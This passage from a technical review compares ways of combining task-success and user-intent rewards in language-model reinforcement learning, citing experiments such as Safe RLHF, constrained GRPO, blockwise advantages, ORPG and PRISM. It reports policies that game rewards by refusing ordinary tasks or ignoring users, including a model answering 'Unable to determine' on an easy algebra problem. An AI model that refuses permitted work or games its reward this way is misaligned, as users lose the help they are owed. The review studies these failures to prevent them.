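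For harmlessness, the references were stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the researchers set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses. A refusal therefore gets a middling score for harmlessness and a very low one for helpfulness. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with different strengths of KL penalty. At every strength, the transformed rewards improved both qualities together more than the raw sum did. Models trained on the raw sum usually did badly on one of the two.

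The method needs graded scores to work this way. A term that is always 0 or 1 still has only two values after the transformation, so the average reward is again a weighted sum plus a constant. In the toy example, declining would still rank first if both terms used the same reference score. The reward would favour careful attempts there only if it multiplied the terms themselves instead of adding their logarithms.

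### Caps

A cap limits how much a term can contribute to the reward. It is useful when a model can collect an easy term repeatedly, such as a bonus for each question it asks or each relevant fact it includes. Sun and colleagues, for example, give their bonus for easy questions only once per conversation.

Capping a single reward term that is either 0 or 1 has the same effect as lowering its weight, so no cap on intent would rank the careful attempt first in the toy example.

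Some caps adjust to each group of rollouts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that average a judge's scores on many criteria. They found that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because the judge separates good responses from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. Giving every criterion the same margin made the rankings less accurate. With one judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the adjustment magnified noise. Their method instead estimates typical low and high scores from each group and clips scores outside that range, so no criterion can create more than a fixed difference between two responses. It ranked responses more accurately than the other methods tested and gave the best results on a writing benchmark. But it still adds the criteria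 together, so a response can make up for failing an important one by meeting several easier ones.

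## Does it help to keep the two signals apart instead of adding them?

Sums, gates and products all turn the two terms into one score before the model learns from them. Developers can also keep the terms separate for longer by setting a minimum for intent and maximising success while meeting it, calculating a separate update for each term, or training a policy for each term and combining the policies.

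### Setting a minimum for intent

In constrained training, the developer chooses a minimum average intent score, m, and looks for the policy with the highest average success that still reaches it:

maximise E[S] subject to E[I] ≥ m

Here E is the average over prompts and rollouts. The usual method turns the constraint into an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and works with

E[S] + λ(E[I] − m)

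Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the model to raise S + λI, as with any weighted sum.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(m − Ī)), where Ī is the average intent score in recent rollouts and η is a small step size.

The weight on the intent reward rises while the model scores below the minimum and falls once it scores above it. A model that has already earned enough of an easy intent reward therefore gains less and less from earning more.

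This can spare the developer from searching for the right weight. Suppose careful attempts in the toy example succeeded 30% of the time and the minimum average intent was 0.6. At λ = 0, ignoring the user ranks first and average intent is 0.1, so λ rises. At λ = 0.4, careful attempts rank first and meet the minimum exactly, so λ stops rising.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. They compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the method's adjustable weight.

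Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The researchers collected new attack prompts and new human judgements during those rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the constraint.

The developer still chooses the trade-off, but by setting a limit instead of a weight. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), a looser limit on harm made responses more helpful but also more harmful. As intended, the multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell afterwards.

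Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used targets to keep training from raising any one score too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, scoring each reply on its similarity to a reference reply and on whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They call the second score "intent", but it doesn't measure what a user wanted. As training raised either score, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. They set the targets near the scores where they estimated that quality peaked. Two constrained methods that kept the model close to the original while reaching the targets did better than adding the scores with fixed weights. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

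### What a minimum average allows

With the original success rate of 20%, the constraint no longer favours careful attempts. A model can meet the same minimum by declining most requests and ignoring the user on the rest.

| Policy | Average intent | Average success | Rollouts that earn both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attempts only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Declining 56% of requests, ignoring the user on 44% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2% |

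The mixture wins because its refusals raise the average enough to make up for the rollouts that ignore the user. The multiplier λ can't prevent this, since at any moment it is just a weight, and no weight makes careful attempts earn the most here. Ignoring the user earns the most when λ is below about 0.56, and declining earns the most above that, so training can swing between the two.

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the best solutions to a constrained problem may all be randomised policies. They also note that this kind of training guarantees only that the average policy over training converges, not the final one. A developer who stops training at the wrong moment could end up with a model that mostly declines or one that mostly ignores the user.

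An average can also hide violations on particular kinds of request. If 80% of requests are so easy that the model always respects the user's wishes, it can violate them on half of the others and still average 0.9.

Stricter statistics on the intent score don't solve the problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on average harm, one with a high-confidence guarantee and the other with a condition on the whole distribution of harm. But in the toy example, exactly 60% of rollouts earn the intent term under both policies, so no test on the intent scores alone can distinguish them.

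Dai and colleagues originally applied their constraint to every response, then switched to an average because it was hard to guarantee that every possible response would be safe. In the toy example, a constraint on every response, taken literally, would allow only declining, because careful attempts go against the user's wishes 40% of the time. A more practical version multiplies the two terms, so a success counts only if the same rollout also respects the user's wishes. This excludes the mixture but makes rewards rare.

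The minimum could instead apply only to successful rollouts, for example by requiring that at least 60% of them respect the user's wishes. Careful attempts meet this requirement, but the mixture doesn't, because its refusals no longer count and only 10% of its successes respect the user's wishes. With this constraint, careful attempts rank first once λ exceeds 1.2. The experiments described here didn't test this version, and it would need a separate penalty for harmful actions in failed rollouts.

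### Constraints in recent training

GRPO can stop the multiplier from working. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that if the algorithm adds the terms before normalizing them, the effective weight on a constraint is

λσ_C / σ_T

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the constraint's scores within the group and σ_T is that of the combined score. If every rollout in a group fails the task, the multiplier cancels, as the weight on length did in the mathematics experiments. When success varies too, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of every other term.

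The method normalizes each term first, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers. The developer specifies how often the model may break each rule. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting both contact with lava and time with a low battery to 1%. In this test, normalizing first made the multipliers more stable. Across the grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, the method met the limits better and maintained or improved task performance. These tests combined success with explicit limits, but the limits are averages, so a mixture like the one in the toy example remains possible.

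The closest test of a user's stated wishes is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks within a budget of tokens, calls to external services or steps. The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. Staying within budget serves as the intent term, and completing the task is the success term.

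The researchers warn that with a single constraint for all budgets, an agent could exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. So they tried giving each budget its own multiplier, which rises when the agent exceeds that budget too often. This prevents trade-offs between budgets, but not between easy and hard tasks with the same budget.

They compared eleven rewards, including these:

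- **Gate:** a rollout that exceeds the budget earns 0, even if it succeeds.
- **Negative gate:** a rollout that exceeds the budget earns −1.
- **Gradual penalty:** the penalty starts at the budget limit and grows smoothly with the amount of overspending.
- **Multiplier and size penalty:** the reward falls by up to 0.5 for overspending at all, depending on the budget's multiplier, and by up to another 0.5 for the amount.

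Penalising overspending led to substantially more success within the budget than either no training or training on success alone. No reward was best on every measure. The gradual penalty most often gave the highest success within a particular budget, the negative gate generally gave the best compliance, and combining a multiplier with a size penalty came closest on average to the best result at each budget.

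The easier term can still dominate under some of these rewards. With the negative gate, an agent that is more likely to overspend than to succeed within the budget gets more reward by stopping immediately, which earns 0, than by making an attempt, which earns less than 0 on average. This may be why the reward with the best compliance wasn't usually the one with the most successes. A budget is unusually easy to measure, so the results may not carry over to permissions or unstated wishes.

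### Giving each term its own part of the response

GRPO normally applies one advantage to every token in a response. If a model solves a problem correctly but reports poor confidence, the same number reinforces or discourages both the solution and the report. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the two:

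1. The model writes a solution, followed by a short analysis and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A program scores the solution for correctness and the confidence report for accuracy.
3. The solution's advantage is its correctness minus the group's average, and it applies only to the solution's tokens.
4. The confidence report's advantage applies only to the tokens after the solution. It compares the report with others in the group that followed an equally correct or incorrect solution.

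The last comparison matters because it is easier to score well on confidence after a correct solution. Suppose two correct solutions come with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and two wrong ones with 0.4 and 0.6. Under a squared-error penalty, the four reports score −0.01, −0.04, −0.16 and −0.36. The report of 0.4 is the better of the two for wrong solutions, but its score is just below the group's average of −0.14. Measured against the average for the two wrong solutions, −0.26, it has an advantage of 0.10.

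The table compares this method with a summed reward (correctness minus the squared error) on MATH500. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, separate | Calibration error, summed | Calibration error, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7% | 67.9% | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 75.0% | 75.1% | 0.043 | 0.032 |
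| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 77.3% | 0.031 | 0.040 |

The two methods did about equally well with the squared error. They differed when the researchers replaced it with a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest confidence but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Training with the summed reward then frequently produced a model that refused to answer. In one example, the model called an ordinary algebra problem unfamiliar, answered "Unable to determine" and reported a confidence of 0.001.

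The arithmetic explains why. If a model is right with probability q and reports q honestly, its expected summed reward is

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the expected reward is −0.19, while refusing with a confidence of 0.001 earns almost 0. Refusing therefore earns more on average unless the model is right more than about 65% of the time. With the squared error, the expected reward is q², which is never below 0, so refusing has no such advantage.

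When the researchers kept the advantages separate, the logarithmic score caused no such collapse. Accuracy reached 76.7% after 1,024 training steps, although it improved more slowly than with the squared error. The reward for confidence is never applied to the solution's tokens, so the model can't earn more reward by producing a worse solution whose confidence is easier to get right.

This experiment tested honest uncertainty and task success directly, and it is the clearest case here of separate terms preventing a lopsided policy. But the method depends on knowing which part of the response each term applies to, and some responses can't be divided this way. When an agent opens a private file to finish a job, the same action affects both success and permissions, and a refusal replaces the whole attempt. The method also needs several correct and several incorrect solutions in each group to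 compare the confidence reports reliably.

### Combining separate gradients

If the same words or actions affect both terms, the algorithm can still calculate a separate gradient for each, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that term. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, then combine the two gradients as follows:

1. Check whether they point in broadly the same direction or in opposing ones.
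2. If they agree, reduce the influence of the larger one. For example, the algorithm can take the square root of the ratio of their sizes, so that a gradient nine times as large counts only three times as much. It then mixes the result with the ordinary sum, using more of it the more closely the gradients agree.
3. If they conflict and the terms are equally important, remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other.
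4. If they conflict and one term has priority, leave its gradient unchanged and remove only the opposing part of the other.

For example, suppose the gradient for success is (1, 0) and the gradient for intent is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on success. If success has priority, the algorithm changes the intent gradient to (0, 1), and the total becomes (1, 1).

Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average scores on three sets of prompts.

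| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without step 2 | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| ORPG without steps 3 and 4 | 5.563 | 6.859 |

Most of the improvement came from balancing gradients that already agreed. Conflicts were rare and appeared only late in training, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well the method handles terms that strongly oppose each other.

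The researchers also trained the model on mathematics with a length limit, giving correctness priority over length. ORPG reached an average accuracy of 66.7%, about one percentage point above the untrained model, with responses 19% shorter. GRPO and GDPO shortened responses much more but lowered accuracy to 60.7% and 59.3%. ORPG also rewarded brevity only among correct answers, which works as a gate, so separate gradients may not explain the whole difference.

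These experiments used scores from trained judges and a length limit, and didn't test whether a model completes a task within a user's permissions. The easier term can still dominate training, because ORPG uses the intent gradient unchanged when no rollout succeeds. A response also still gets no extra credit for earning both rewards, because each gradient improves the average of its own term.

### Combining separate policies

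Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the terms apart until the model chooses each token. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns the kinds of response that do badly on any of them. To avoid training several complete models, all the policies share one language model. Each has its own prefix, a short set of learned numbers that changes how the model responds. Training works like this:

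1. For each token, the model calculates logits with every prefix.
2. The program multiplies each positive policy's logits by a weight, adds them, and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's logits. It then samples the next token from the result.
3. Each reward scores the finished rollouts and provides the advantages for its own positive policy. These updates change both that policy's prefix and the shared model.
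4. The negative policy learns from responses that scored badly, but its updates change only its prefix.

The developer can change how much weight each policy gets without retraining. On a tool-calling test, giving a policy more weight improved what its reward measured. But each token requires more computation, about three times as much for two rewards.

The next table shows the share of answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that were both correct and in the required format.

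| Training | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Summed reward | 6.3% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Product | 9.6% | 11.2% | 24.1% |
| GDPO | 8.7% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| PRISM | 28.4% | 25.7% | 28.6% |

PRISM did best with every model, but its lead was small for the largest one. Averaged over all the science tests, it beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with the DeepSeek model and by 0.6 with Qwen2.5-3B. Much of the gain came from formatting. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model used the correct format in 81% of answers with PRISM and at most 28% with the other methods, but its accuracy was only two to five points higher than with those methods.

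The larger Qwen model also shows a mild form of the original problem. Every method improved its formatting but lowered its accuracy on GPQA. Accuracy fell least with PRISM, from 33.9% to 31.9%, and fell to between 28.8% and 29.9% with the other methods.

Liang and colleagues also tested tool calling, helpfulness and harmlessness, where PRISM's gains were mostly small. They didn't test permissions, clarifying questions or honest uncertainty.

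An easy term can still dominate after separate training, because adding the policies' logits gives more influence to the more certain policy. Suppose two positive policies have equal weight and there is no negative policy. Refusing is easy to learn, so the intent policy refuses with 99.99% probability, while the success policy attempts the task with 90% probability. If the choice depends on a single token, the combined model refuses about 97% of the time.
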